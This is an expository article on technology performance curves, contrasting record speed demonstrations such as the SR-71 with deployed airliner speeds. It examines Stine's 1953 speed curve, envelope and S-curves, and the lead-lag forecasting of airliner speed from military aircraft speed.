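# Record demonstrations versus deployed performance in technology performance curves

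## What a performance curve plots, and the stages between a first demonstration and wide use

A performance curve plots one measure of a technology's ability, such as speed, against time. Forecasters collect past results, fit a line through them and extend it into the future, as the US Air Force did for speed in 1953. The curve depends heavily on which results they include. On 28 July 1976, two US Air Force officers, Eldon Joersz and George Morgan, flew an SR-71 Blackbird reconnaissance jet over California at 3,529.56 km/h, or about 2,193 mph. This was the fastest crewed jet flight on record, and the record still stood in 2016, according to *40 Years Ago Today* by the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which keeps official aviation records. *Quest for Performance* (Loftin, 1985), a history of aircraft design written for NASA, gives the cruising speed of the Boeing 747, a large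 airliner of the same year, as about 530 mph. The speed plotted for jet aircraft in 1976 could therefore differ by a factor of about four, depending on which of the two was used.

A record demonstration is the best result that anyone has achieved at least once, under conditions chosen by the people attempting it. Joersz and Morgan set the Blackbird's official speed record by flying a straight 25 km course at 80,600 feet, turning round and flying it again, and averaging the two runs. Only 135 pilots ever qualified on the aircraft, and Lockheed built 32 of them. The official record need not be the fastest flight that took place. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the pair had flown the same course at the same speed a day earlier, but cloud kept observers from confirming the altitude. According to Code One Magazine's *Absolute Blackbirds*, several pilots beat the official figure on flights that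 were not sanctioned as record attempts.

The 747's speed is a case of deployed performance, meaning what the machines in regular use deliver to their ordinary users. Scheduled US airlines flew 188.5 billion passenger-miles in 1976, and none of those passengers came anywhere near 2,000 mph. (Concorde had begun supersonic passenger service in Europe that January, for very few travellers.)

### S-curves and the envelope over them

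The simplest way to use a performance curve is to fit a straight line or an exponential to past data and extend it into the future. Hetman, in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace advisory group, notes that this technique was the most popular one, though some forecasters called it "naive". Forecasters who use it assume that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it with only slight changes.

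For a single technical approach the assumption tends to fail in a familiar way. Progress is slow while engineers learn the basics, then fast, then slow again as the approach nears some limit. The plot looks like a stretched letter S, hence S-curve. A common formula for it is the logistic function:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here P is performance in year t, L is the ceiling, k sets how steep the climb is, and m is the year in which performance reaches half the ceiling. Long before year m, the curve is almost identical to exponential growth, so a forecaster with only early data cannot tell how high the ceiling is, or whether there is one. Propeller aircraft had a ceiling because a propeller loses efficiency as its tips approach the speed of sound. In Loftin's account, the piston-engined aeroplane had reached a plateau by the end of the Second World War, with little prospect of major improvement.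 The last generation of piston airliners cruised at about 330 mph.

Then the jet engine arrived and speeds rose again. An envelope curve is meant to capture this. The forecaster draws the S-curves of successive technologies that serve the same function, then draws one line over their tops that touches each in turn. In an invented example, three overlapping S-curves, A, B and C, each start later than the last and level off higher. Their ceilings are 100, 300 and 900, their halfway years are 10, 30 and 50, and k is 0.25 for all three.

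| Year | A | B | C | Best machine | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 50 | 59 |
| 20 | 92 | 23 | 0 | 92 | 102 |
| 30 | 99 | 150 | 6 | 150 | 177 |
| 40 | 100 | 277 | 68 | 277 | 307 |
| 50 | 100 | 298 | 450 | 450 | 532 |
| 60 | 100 | 300 | 832 | 832 | 921 |

Each technology's performance levels off, but the envelope keeps tripling every twenty years, so it forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical scale. In year 20, a forecaster who looked only at A would predict stagnation. One who trusted the envelope would expect something like B to take over, even without knowing what B was. Hetman considers this the method's main advantage.

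In the sketch, the envelope touches each S-curve at only one point, at about 78% of that technology's ceiling, and is above every existing machine the rest of the time. In year 27, when B catches up with A at just under 100, the envelope is at 150. There is also no guarantee that a technology C will follow B. Hetman expected a long enough envelope to bend into an S-curve itself, and was unimpressed by claims that envelopes could help forecasters spot coming breakthroughs, because writers had been reusing the same examples for a decade.

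The term "S-curve" can be confusing because forecasters also use it for the spread of a technology among its users, with few buyers at first, then many, then saturation. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes the S-curve this way, as the path of a new technology through deployment and development to maturity or market saturation. The performance curve has miles per hour on its vertical axis, while the adoption curve has market share. A technology can be near the top of one curve and the bottom of the other, and the table above doesn't show how many people own a B.

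### Seven things a forecast can be about

Hetman's report has a list that helps to keep these apart, adapted from a book edited by the American forecasting scholar James R. Bright. It sets out seven levels to which a forecast may be addressed:

1. Scientists will acquire a certain knowledge of nature.
2. Someone will demonstrate a new technical capability in the laboratory.
3. Engineers will build that capability into a full-scale prototype and try it in the field.
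4. Someone will put the technology to its first operational use. For a commercial product this means its introduction to the market.
5. Users will adopt it widely, as measured by units in use, output or sales.
6. Certain social and economic consequences will follow from its use.
7. Future economic, political, social and technical conditions will require some new capability.

The first six items form a rough sequence, and a technology can stop at any point along it. The last item instead starts with a need and works back to the technology that would meet it.

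Laboratory demonstrations and prototypes establish feasibility, which means that something can be done at all, whatever it costs and however rarely it succeeds. Wide use depends on adoption, which means that many users choose a technology and keep using it. The Hughes H-4 Hercules, a wooden flying boat with a 320-foot wingspan and more than twice the wing area of a 747, was feasible but never adopted. Howard Hughes flew it once, in November 1947, for about a mile at a height of 70 feet, and it then stayed in a hangar for over thirty years. It is a valid point on a performance curve of aircraft size, and the highest one for 1947, even though it was never used for transport.

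The jet engine passed through all of these stages, and its dates show how far apart they can be. The laboratory demonstration came in April 1937, when Frank Whittle ran a jet engine on a test bench in England. A full-scale prototype, the German Heinkel He 178, flew in August 1939. First operational use came in the closing months of the Second World War for air forces, and in 1952 for airlines, with the British de Havilland Comet. Wide adoption took longer. The authorities grounded the Comet in 1954 after several had broken up in flight. The American Boeing 707, which according to Boeing first flew in December 1957, entered airline service in October 1958, and jets took over the main routes in the decade after that. US airline traffic, including propeller aircraft, grew from 32.5 billion passenger-miles in 1959 to 136.1 billion in 1969.

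The engine took about two years to get from bench to prototype, fifteen to carry paying passengers, and more than twenty to become the normal way to fly. Later forecasters tried to use such gaps to estimate the average lag in aviation between the first demonstration of a level of performance and its regular use.

Most of the work done in those years would not show up on a speed chart. Loftin gives speed as only part of the reason jets transformed aviation. Jet engines also weighed far less for the power they gave, and they could run for thousands of hours without a major overhaul. The 747's engines developed nearly four times as much power per pound as those of the Super Constellation, one of the last big piston airliners. Fuel efficiency took the longest to catch up. Loftin puts the type of engine used on jet airliners of the early 1960s about 20% below the best piston engine in overall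 efficiency, and only the later type fitted to the 747 matched it. That was some three decades after Whittle's bench run, and long after jets had become faster than piston aircraft.

### Capability and the "state of the art"

Hetman uses "state of the art" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it means the best anyone can do, and so the record. The report first defines the term in a way that sounds like the everyday sense, as the highest degree of technical accomplishment achievable at a given time. It then ties the term to the best *implemented* technology of the period and contrasts it with technological capability. Capability requires only that the technology works, while implementation also requires that someone has found it worth paying for, which Hetman calls economic or market feasibility.

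The state of the art can therefore advance without any technical progress. If fuel becomes cheap, or a government subsidises a route, a machine that engineers could have built ten years earlier becomes worth building. Technical capability can also improve for years while the best implemented technology stays the same.

The distinction is hard to apply, and Hetman doubted that forecasters could make much practical use of it, because technology and market keep acting on each other. The Air Force operated the Blackbird for about three decades, so by Hetman's criterion it was implemented technology for a customer that needed photographs of hostile territory and had a military budget to pay for them. For a customer who needed to get four hundred people across an ocean at an affordable fare, the best implemented technology of 1976 was the 747. "State of the art" therefore identifies a particular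 machine only when the user is specified, and a chart that mixes military and civil aircraft omits that information.

### Where the forecasts go wrong

The central error in reading performance curves is using data from one level to forecast another. Hetman complained that forecasters left scientific findings, engineering developments, diffusion and social effects "loosely and thoughtlessly intermingled", and wanted analysts to settle first which level they were addressing. The usual definitions of the field do little to separate these levels. The National Research Council's definition covers predicting a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance "or rate of diffusion". This fairly describes what forecasters do, but a good forecast of performance does not provide a forecast of diffusion.

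Suppose a forecaster in 1976 had wanted to predict how fast people would cross the Atlantic in 2000, and had started from a curve of record speeds. Extending the curve would give only an estimate of the record in 2000. To predict passenger speeds, the forecaster would also have to assume that airliners reach record speeds after some lag, that this lag stays constant, and that airlines and their customers will be willing to pay for the extra speed. Each assumption needs its own evidence, which the record speeds don't provide, however many there are and however closely they fit the curve.

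A record curve is still the right kind of data for a question about feasibility, such as whether any crewed jet will pass a given speed by a given year. It also puts a rough ceiling on deployed performance, since a fleet in daily service will not normally outrun the best machine anyone has flown. But a forecaster who extended the crewed-jet speed record upwards from 1976 would have been wrong even about the record, which had not risen forty years later.

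A record curve also cannot go down. D'Urso and Cenciotti (2026) report in *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* that the Blackbird last flew on 9 October 1999 and that NASA has been looking into whether one could fly again. A chart of records still shows 2,193 mph, even though no Blackbird has flown for more than a quarter of a century.

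## How the speed curves of the 1950s and 1960s were built

Officers at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the 1953 speed curve. G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, published an account of it in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), when he was working closely with the office's former chief, Colonel William O. Davis. Stine goes through the points one at a time and then extends the line, so a reader can rebuild the curve and see which machines are on it.

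According to Stine, the officers wanted to convince people that space flight was on its way and that the Air Force "should get moving". The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in his Technium essay *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, says the generals wanted some idea of what to fund because new aircraft took decades to design, approve and deliver. Both reasons could be true. The accounts also differ over the data. Kelly says the officers plotted only aircraft, from the Wright brothers onwards, while Stine starts with a man on foot in 30,000 BC and may have added the older points himself. The two accounts are not independent, because Kelly took the story from *The Spike*, a book by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, who had read Stine.

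Bold speed forecasts were not unusual in 1953. Science News published *20,000 Miles-per-Hour Jet Flights Predicted* on 7 March that year, when the official air speed record was just under 700 mph.

### The points on the curve

The first speed on Stine's list is Mach 1, the speed of sound, which is about 760 mph at sea level and 660 mph in the cold air where jets cruise. The second is orbital velocity, about 17,500 mph, which keeps a satellite in a low orbit. The third is escape velocity, about 25,000 mph, which takes a craft away from the Earth for good.

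| Date | Vehicle | Stine's speed | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 BC | Person running | 10 mph | Ordinary performance |
| 2000 BC | Horse and rider | 30 mph | Ordinary performance, at a gallop |
| 1800 | Sailing ship | 40 mph | Doubtful |
| 1830 | Stephenson's locomotive | 10 mph | Vehicle in common use |
| 1903 | Wright aeroplane | 30 mph | Prototype |
| 1905 | Pennsylvania Special, a train | 128 mph | One-off record claim |
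| 1920s | Aeroplane | 200 mph | One-off records by racing aircraft |
| Late 1930s | Aeroplane | 500 mph | One-off record |
| 1947 | Aeroplane | Mach 1 | Military research aircraft |
| 1952 | Aeroplane | Mach 2 | Military research aircraft |
| 1957–59 | Uncrewed rocket | Orbital, then escape velocity | Single launches on adapted missiles |

The last column, which is not Stine's, shows that the kind of result changes along the line. Most points before 1900 represent things that ordinary people rode or did, while none after 1900 represents a vehicle in common use.

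The early points are too low for a chart of records, which changes the shape of the curve. Gwern's *Peak Pre-Modern Human Speed* gives 26 mph for the fastest sprinters, 44 mph for thoroughbred horses and 55 mph for quarter horses, an American breed of short-distance racer. It estimates that the fastest speed a person could safely reach before modern machinery was between 75 mph, which cliff divers reach, and 107 mph, its upper limit for iceboats. Stine's speeds rise about thirteenfold between the runner and the 1905 train. If a forecaster used records throughout and started from 75 mph, the speeds would less than double by 1905. The early part of the line would be nearly flat, the climb after 1900 would look more sudden, and the trend would mostly describe one half-century.

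### Checking the doubtful speeds

Stine's entry for the ship, 40 mph in 1800, is the oddest. It is hard to think of any seagoing ship of that time that could have gone so fast. Even the fastest clippers of the 1850s logged only about 22 knots, or 25 mph. Popular Science lists the first voyage round the world, which ended in 1522, at 5 mph.

The speed given for Stephenson's locomotive, 10 mph in 1830, is closer to a cautious working speed than to a record, since his *Rocket* reached about 30 mph at the Rainhill trials in 1829. *Popular Science* reports a train covering 26 miles at 60 mph in 1848. Starting the railway at 10 mph rather than 30 makes its proportional increase in speed by 1905 look about three times as large as it was.

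The evidence for the 1905 figure is weak. The Pennsylvania Special, an express between New York and Chicago, supposedly ran three miles near Elida, Ohio, in 85 seconds, or 127 mph. The claim rests on times that people noted at two places along the line. If their clocks disagreed by half a minute, the true speed could have been 94 mph. The claim would also mean that an ordinary express beat the steam record that railway historians accept, the 126 mph that the British locomotive *Mallard* reached in 1938 while pulling a car full of measuring instruments.

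Railways of the period produced several such numbers. According to a University of Houston radio series on the history of machines, onboard recorders clocked the Empire State Express locomotive No. 999 at 82 mph, but unofficial timers made it 112 mph, which is the speed in the books. Stine attached his number to the wrong train, but it happens to be about right for the rail record of 1905, because an experimental electric railcar near Berlin had reached 130 mph in October 1903.

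He also left out cars. According to the University of Houston's *Inventing Speed*, a Stanley steam car had reached 150 mph by 1907. That run ended in a crash before anyone could time a full mile, but a Stanley had officially reached about 127 mph the year before, and no aeroplane came close to that until 1913.

The Wright figure depends on what one measures against. Orville Wright covered 120 feet in 12 seconds on the first flight, which is 6.8 mph over the ground. He was flying into a wind of more than 20 mph, so his speed through the air was about 30 mph, and Stine used that. (Kelly has the 6.8 but gives it in kilometres per hour.)

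Stine rounded up the speed for the late 1930s. The official record, set in April 1939 by a Messerschmitt built for the purpose, was 469 mph. The 1947 date for Mach 1 is correct. Chuck Yeager passed it that October in the Bell X-1, a rocket aircraft released from a bomber. The date for Mach 2 is a year early. Scott Crossfield first flew at twice the speed of sound on 20 November 1953, reaching 1,291 mph in another air-launched rocket aircraft, the Douglas Skyrocket. The one-year error is invisible on a chart that spans thirty thousand years, but the officers could not have had the Mach 2 point before the last weeks of 1953.

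The official speed records for the same years are lower. The Technium gives the 1947 record as just over 1,000 km/h (about 620 mph), set in a Lockheed Shooting Star, and the last of four new records in 1953 as 1,215 km/h (755 mph), set in an F-100 Super Sabre. Both were jet fighters that took off from a runway. On 12 December 1953, Yeager reached roughly 1,600 mph, about twice the F-100's speed, in the Bell X-1A, another air-launched rocket aircraft. The top speed of 1953 could therefore be 755 mph or 1,600 mph, even without considering airliners.

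### A change of vehicle at every step

Stine noticed that the speed of each means of transport levelled off in turn and that each big jump in speed came from a new device, a pattern forecasters later built into the envelope curve. New devices often started out slower than the old ones. By Stine's figures, the aeroplane of 1903 was no faster than a horse and less than a quarter as fast as the train of 1905.

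His envelope steepens as it rises. Speed increased by a factor of about four in the 3,900 years between the horse, at 30 mph, and the train, at 128 mph. It increased by a factor of ten in the 48 years between the train and Crossfield's Skyrocket, and by a factor of nearly fourteen in the four years between the Skyrocket and the first satellite. Most of the steepening comes from that last step, and the satellite differs from everything before it in two ways.

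The curve jumps between aeroplanes and satellites partly for physical reasons. An aeroplane has to push through the air for the whole journey, so each extra mile per hour takes more fuel and heats the skin. A rocket burns for a few minutes, leaves the air and coasts. A satellite in low orbit has to travel at about 17,500 mph, because gravity pulls anything much slower back to Earth. Engineers therefore could not work up to that speed with satellites at 5,000 and then 10,000 mph.

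The other difference is that the rockets carried no crew. Stine says that the crewed and uncrewed curves split here. By the end of 1960 uncrewed rockets had passed 25,000 mph, while the fastest pilot, in the X-15 rocket aircraft, had flown at about 2,200 mph, less than a tenth of that. Stine saw that the aeroplane's curve was flattening after Mach 2, so he had to count uncrewed vehicles to keep the line rising through the late 1950s. He expected crews to reach orbital velocity in 1961, as Yuri Gagarin did that April, and escape velocity "much sooner than anyone believes possible".

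### From ordinary graph paper to reversed logarithms

Stine then changed the graph paper twice. On ordinary paper, where equal distances represent equal amounts of speed or time, the curve lies almost flat for thousands of years and then rises steeply at the right-hand edge. Exponential growth has this shape, so he moved to semi-logarithmic paper, where each step up the speed axis multiplies the speed by a fixed factor and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Stine's curve still bent upwards, because the percentage growth rate was increasing.

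Next he plotted speed on a logarithmic scale against time on a "reverse-log scale." This kind of scale shows the number of years left before a chosen future date, spaced logarithmically and decreasing to the right, so the stretch from 100 years left to 10 is as wide as the stretch from 10 to one. The recent past takes up most of the axis. He reported that the line still turned upwards.

Stine thought people found this hard to accept because of how they pictured progress. Laymen, in his view, imagine that it will level off from now on. Scientists draw a line of constant slope, so in 1930, about a decade before the first controlled nuclear reaction, they predicted it would happen no earlier than 2000. Science-fiction writers, including Stine, had used a plain exponential, which gave space flight in about 1975. Since all these forecasts had been too cautious, he concluded that the right curve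 was steeper than an exponential. The past errors give his argument some force, but they don't justify any particular steeper curve.

### How a speed becomes infinite on a fixed date

An exponential, however steep, gives a finite speed for every date. To get an infinite one in a particular year the forecaster needs a different kind of function, and the simplest is

v = C / (T − t)^a

where v is speed, t is the year, T is a fixed future year, and C and a are positive constants. As t approaches T, the quantity T − t shrinks towards zero and v grows without limit. The line on the graph gets closer and closer to vertical at T, which is what Stine meant by saying that the curve "goes asymptotic".

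The annual growth rate in this formula is a/(T − t). With a = 2 and T = 1982, speed grows at 4% a year in 1932, 20% a year in 1972 and 200% a year in 1981. If a = 1, each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many doublings occur before T.

Taking logarithms gives

log v = log C − a log(T − t)

which is a straight line on Stine's last kind of graph paper. There is a catch. To draw the time axis at all, the forecaster must already have picked the date from which to count backwards. If that date is exactly T, the points fall on a straight line. If it is later than T they bend upwards, and if it is earlier they bend downwards. Stine's line bent upwards, so on this formula his data pointed to a date of infinite speed earlier than the one he had counted back from. He doesn't say what that was.

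He also gives no formula or calculation for his best-known result, that crewed vehicles would "achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982", and he may well have extended the line by eye. But the formula has three unknowns, C, T and a, so any three suitable points from his own data, with Yeager's flight at 700 mph, are enough to calculate the date.

| Points used | Year of infinite speed |
|---|---|
| Wright aeroplane (30 mph, 1903), Mach 1 (1947), first satellite (17,500 mph, 1957) | About 1960 |
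| Wright aeroplane (30 mph, 1903), Mach 1 (1947), first crewed orbit (17,500 mph, 1961) | About 1967 |
| Stephenson's locomotive (10 mph, 1830), Pennsylvania Special (128 mph, 1905), Mach 1 (1947) | About 2230 |

If the uncrewed satellite is the last point, the curve reaches infinite speed before Stine's essay appeared. If the curve excludes all rockets, that date moves later by more than two and a half centuries. Stine's date of 1982 falls between the two, and the data give no reason to prefer it.

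If we accept 1982 anyway, fitting the formula to Mach 1 in 1947 and crewed orbit in 1961 gives an exponent a of about 6.3. On that curve, crews would have travelled at nearly 600,000 mph in 1970 and 18 million mph in 1975, and would have passed the speed of light at the start of 1978. The fastest anyone had actually travelled by 1982 was 24,791 mph, during Apollo 10's return from the Moon in May 1969.

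Stine admitted that he had no idea how such speeds were possible. He inferred that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming within twenty years, because the curve could not continue without one. This reasoning is backwards, because when a fitted formula gives an infinite value for a physical quantity, the usual conclusion is that the formula stops applying before then.

Stine also found support in other curves. The same method implied that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun gives out. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, a mailing-list post with a passage from *The Spike*, points out that a fast starship would need energy on roughly that scale. By his reckoning, pushing 100 tons to 99.99% of the speed of light would take more than 220 million megatons. (The standard formula gives about 150 million,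 which is the same order of magnitude.) The curves agree because Stine treated them all in the same way, so they aren't independent evidence for one another.

It is unclear how seriously Stine meant the essay. Broderick thinks it was a provocation, written with a "perfect poker face" to goad science-fiction writers whom Stine found timid, and a 1986 sequel left out the wildest trends. But Stine says in the essay that he used trend curves in his day job, where they were particularly useful for selling "a screwball concept to management".

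### Envelope curves become a method

In the 1960s forecasters turned this kind of drawing into a named technique with its own literature. Robert Ayres, an American physicist turned economist, was among its main defenders. In *Turning point*, Ayres (2006) summed up his earlier case for it by saying that an economy has so much momentum that past trends are more likely to continue than not. That argument is poor for a single machine, whose performance levels off, but better for the envelope. The momentum behind the envelope comes from the combined effort of laboratories, companies and governments, which can move to a new device when an old one reaches its limit.

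Hetman says that for this to work, a forecaster must assume that the pace of development has a kind of inertia and that each new system takes over before the old one has used up its possibilities. If there is a gap between the two, the envelope has a flat stretch, and nobody can tell at the time whether progress has paused or ended.

Hetman also describes a variant, the "functional capability curve", which plots the greatest capability of any technique that can perform a given function. When the function is going fast, the curve ignores everything else a user might want from the machine, so a capsule that circles the Earth and lands a few hundred miles from where it started ranks above every airliner.

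The report's own example is a chart of speed from 1750 to 2000. It rises from express trains and cars through piston-engine aircraft, gas turbines and missiles to satellite velocity and chemical rockets at escape velocity. The line then continues through a nuclear rocket and interplanetary craft to interstellar spacecraft. Stine's curve had mixed ordinary vehicles with records and prototypes, and this one also includes machines that nobody had built. The United States had tested nuclear rocket engines on the ground, but it cancelled the programme in 1973, four years before the report came out, and no such rocket had flown.

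The choice of mathematical function still mattered as much as it had for Stine. The report also includes an S-curve for combat aircraft with orbital velocity as its ceiling, so a similar history leads to a plateau at 17,400 mph instead of to interstellar travel.

Ayres's later work, *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987), gives a reason to doubt that replacements will arrive on time. It describes progress as a series of barriers and breakthroughs. Inventors may work for decades against a barrier that everyone can see. Once someone gets past it, research is very productive at first and then less and less so, until the next barrier. Seventeenth-century scientists, for example, knew that finding a ship's position needed a clock that would keep accurate time on a rolling deck, but a spring-driven clock had to wait for good spring steel, which was hard to make before Benjamin Huntsman's process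 of the 1740s. Ayres thinks that engineers can often foresee what lies behind a barrier, but the extended envelope also gives a date, and he calls the exact timing "undoubtedly very difficult to predict".

### What the curve-makers had to say about adoption

None of these curves shows the number of users. In another 1961 essay, *Time for Tom Swift*, Stine set out some of Davis's ideas on space flight, which started from the principle that a practical transport system must be "suitable for an aged grandmother visiting her grandchildren". This demanding standard of deployed performance would exclude every point after 1900 on Stine's speed curve except perhaps the train, but he did not apply it there. When discussing the curve, he says only that it takes time to get from experimental hardware to practical devices and that this time is getting shorter, though he gives no figures to show it.

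In his 1987 study, Ayres notes that many years passed between the Wright brothers' first successful aeroplane and one that was ready for the market, and that a new product might not succeed there. He treats market growth and technological progress as related cycles, each with its own causes. Hetman had distinguished capability from the best implemented technology, but he printed the speed envelope without marking which machines belonged to each category.

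So the authors knew about adoption. What they lacked was any step in the method at which the knowledge could change the line.

### Critics, and a change of mind

Hetman objected to extrapolation mainly because it assumes continuity and so gives the past too much influence over the future. The remedy was to "get behind the trend", find the factors that had produced it and watch for changes in them. For speed after 1945, that would have meant looking at funding. The X-1, the Skyrocket, the X-15 and the big rockets were all government projects of the Cold War, most of them military, and their budgets could be cut.

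In *Futurism*, a review for the US Office of Naval Research, Oxenfeldt (1973), a professor of business at Columbia University, wrote that the field would be "an abject failure" if one judged it by how well it described the future. He thought forecasts of limited, measurable things "may come fairly close to the mark", and mentioned the speed of transport as one of the few quantities that futurists dealt with. In his view, futurists mostly wanted to motivate people to bring a future about or prevent it, and would knowingly make forecasts that were almost certain to be wrong. The Air Force officers' curve fits that description rather well if Stine was right about their motives, since a chart can help to win money for rockets even if it predicts 1982 poorly.

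By 1970 the curve of rising top speeds had reached a general audience through *Future Shock*, a bestseller by the American writer Alvin Toffler about the acceleration of modern life. Observational Epidemiology's *Back when 50 miles was a long way* (2013) quotes the anthropologist David Graeber, who called Toffler's use of acceleration "particularly unfortunate". By Graeber's account, the top speed at which people could travel stayed around 25 mph for most of history, reached 100 mph by 1900 and then seemed to grow exponentially for seventy years, a period that ended around the time Toffler was writing.

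The British science-fiction writer Charles Stross objects instead to the choice of measure. In a passage quoted in *The Perils of Extrapolation* (Frase, 2011), he says that around 1950 everyone pictured the future in terms of faster transport, while the large improvements were about to come in handling information. According to Stross, a graph of computing power up to 1900 looks much like the graph of maximum speed. Someone with both graphs in 1950 could not have told from their shapes which trend was near its end.

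Broderick objects to how Stine built his curves, calling them "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". He adds that athletes keep breaking records as they eat and train better, yet nobody concludes that a runner will one day cover a mile in under a tenth of a second. This criticism seems right about Stine but a little too harsh as a judgment of envelope curves in general, since a line across different machines can be informative when they all do the same job for the same people. Horses, trains and airliners arguably do, but an unoccupied rocket does a different job.

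Ayres had changed his views considerably by 2006. He still thought inertia was the strongest argument for continued growth, but he no longer believed that anyone could take exponential growth until 2100 for granted. Several of its drivers seemed exhausted to him. For example, engineers had made the largest gains in turning fuel into useful work before 1970. In the sustainable world he sketches for 2100, travel is "much more expensive (and less pleasant)" than in 2006, and there is no prospect of a private jet for every household. For medium distances he recommends magnetically levitated trains that travel at 300 to 500 km/h. Their top speed, about 310 mph, is slightly slower than the last piston-engined airliners.

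## Predicting airliner speed from military speed

In June 1962 Ralph Lenz, a forecaster at the US Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division, published a speed chart. Its upper line showed how fast combat aircraft had flown since the 1920s, and its lower line showed transport aircraft, which had reached the same speeds some years later. Anyone who knew the delay could forecast transport speeds from combat speeds. The chart at least separated rocket aircraft from passenger vehicles, which envelope curves had put on a single line.

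Lenz had worked on forecasting methods since at least 1959, when he wrote his MIT master's thesis, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*, under the computer engineer Jay Forrester. Other forecasters continued to use the 1962 chart. *R&D Contributions to Aviation Progress* (1972), a joint study by the US Defense Department, NASA and the Department of Transportation known as RADCAP, included an updated version. Hawxhurst (1974) took the chart from Ayres for *Net Technical Assessment*, a report for the Pentagon's research agency, and Hetman was still using it in 1977.

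### How a lead-lag forecast works

The method, which forecasters of the time called trend correlation, has four steps:

1. Choose a speed that both kinds of aircraft have reached.
2. Find the year in which each kind first reached it.
3. Subtract the earlier year from the later one to get the lag.
4. Move the leader's more recent speeds forward by the lag to get the follower's future speeds.

Suppose a forecaster in 1958 measures the lag between military and airliner speeds at 550 mph. The Lockheed P-80, a jet fighter with a top speed of 558 mph, joined US squadrons in 1945. The Boeing 707, which cruised at about 550 mph, entered service with US airlines in 1958, so the lag is 13 years. The newest American fighter of 1958, the Lockheed F-104 Starfighter, could reach about 1,320 mph, or Mach 2. With a 13-year lag, the forecaster would predict Mach 2 airliners in 1971. The SR-71 entered service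 in 1966 and flew at more than Mach 3, so the same lag would put Mach 3 airliners in 1979.

In symbols, the forecast is

A(t) = M(t − L)

where A is airliner speed, M is military speed, t is the year and L is the lag. The appeal of the method is that the forecaster doesn't have to fit a curve or guess at a ceiling. As long as the forecast looks no further ahead than L years, every speed in it is one that military aircraft have already reached. Beyond that the forecaster has to extrapolate the military line as well, and all the old problems come back.

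The weak point is the lag, L, which Hetman thought hard to identify because the leader and the follower rarely have exactly the same capability, so the forecaster has to interpolate. American piston airliners of the mid-1950s cruised at about 330 mph and the 707 at 550. A forecaster who drew a line between the two to find a date for 440 mph would get a year in which no American airliner cruised near that speed.

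Hetman also wrote that the method is justified only if the two technologies develop in parallel, either because technology passes from one to the other or because both have a common cause. The same report describes a related method, the multiple-trend forecast, which is safer because its trends are linked by arithmetic, unlike the speeds of fighters and airliners. For example, passenger-miles equal the miles that aircraft fly, times the average number of seats, times the share of seats filled, so a forecaster who gets those three right will also get passenger-miles right.

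### Three series and their lags

The table below compares official air speed records with the speeds of the fastest US military aircraft in service and typical airliners, in miles per hour. The year 1958 has two rows because the 707 entered service that October, when nearly all airline passengers still flew in propeller planes.

| Year | Official record | Fastest US military aircraft in service | Typical airliner cruise | Record ÷ airliner | Military ÷ airliner |
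|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 441 (Macchi M.C.72) | 234 (Boeing P-26) | 190 (Douglas DC-2) | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 1958, piston | 1,404 (F-104) | 1,320 (F-104) | 330 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| 1958, jet | 1,404 (F-104) | 1,320 (F-104) | 550 (Boeing 707) | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1976 | 2,193 (SR-71) | 2,100 (SR-71) | 530 (Boeing 747) | 4.1 | 4.0 |

The ratios overstate the gap somewhat, because they compare top speeds with cruising speeds. They also show that speed records were a poor guide to military speeds before the war but a good one afterwards. In 1935 the record belonged to an Italian racing seaplane that was almost 90% faster than the best American fighter. The fastest landplane that year, Howard Hughes's racer, had reached 352 mph. By 1958 ordinary squadrons flew the type of aircraft that held the record, and the speeds in the two military columns were nearly equal.

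The same figures show how old each airliner's speed was, meaning how many years earlier the leaders had first reached it.

| Year | Airliner speed | Record passed it in | Years behind | US military aircraft in service reached it in | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 190 | 1920 | 15 | 1932 | 3 |
| 1958, piston | 330 | 1929 | 29 | 1940 | 18 |
| 1958, jet | 550 | 1945 | 13 | 1945 | 13 |
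| 1976 | 530 | 1945 | 31 | 1945 | 31 |

The 31 years in the last row are not a completed lag. Airliners reached jet speed in 1958, 13 years after fighters, and then stayed there, so they fell another year behind with every year that passed. (The 20 mph between the 707 and the 747 is within the range of speeds at which either might cruise.)

These numbers agree with what RADCAP reported from the updated version of Lenz's chart. As combat aircraft got faster, transports took longer to match them. The jet airliners of the late 1950s shortened the lag somewhat, but it "quickly lengthened again".

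### Why the lag grew

A constant lag requires both speeds to grow at the same rate. On a chart with a logarithmic speed axis, such as Lenz's, steady growth at equal rates appears as two parallel lines. From 1935 to 1958, the speed of the fastest US military aircraft in service rose from 234 to 1,320 mph, a continuous growth rate of about 7.5% a year. Airliner speed rose from 190 to 550 mph, or about 4.6% a year.

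In one year, then, airliners gained 4.6%. Military aircraft had needed only about 0.61 of a year to gain the same amount. Each calendar year therefore moved airliners just 0.61 of a year along the military line, and they fell behind by the other 0.39. In general, if the leader grows at rate g and the follower at rate h, the lag changes by

1 − h/g

years per year. Over the 23 years from 1935 to 1958 this adds nine years to the original three, for a total of 12, close to the 13 in the table. If h falls to zero, the lag grows by a full year every year, as it did after 1958.

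A careful forecaster in 1958 would have noticed that the lag was growing and assumed it would keep growing. If airliner speeds rose 4.6% a year, they would go from 550 mph to Mach 2 (1,320 mph) in 19 years. The predicted date for Mach 2 would then move from 1971 to 1977, and the date for the SR-71's speed from 1979 to 1987.

Hawxhurst, who wanted to forecast Soviet weapons from American ones, adjusted the lag differently, reasoning that Soviet progress would be "surprise free" for a period equal to the lag divided by the relative Soviet effort. If the Soviet Union worked twice as hard as the United States, a six-year American lead would allow only three years of prediction. Hawxhurst gives no simple way to measure effort, but the idea is sensible and fits airliners rather well, because the lag can become arbitrarily long if airlines and their suppliers put little effort into going faster.

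### The jump of 1956

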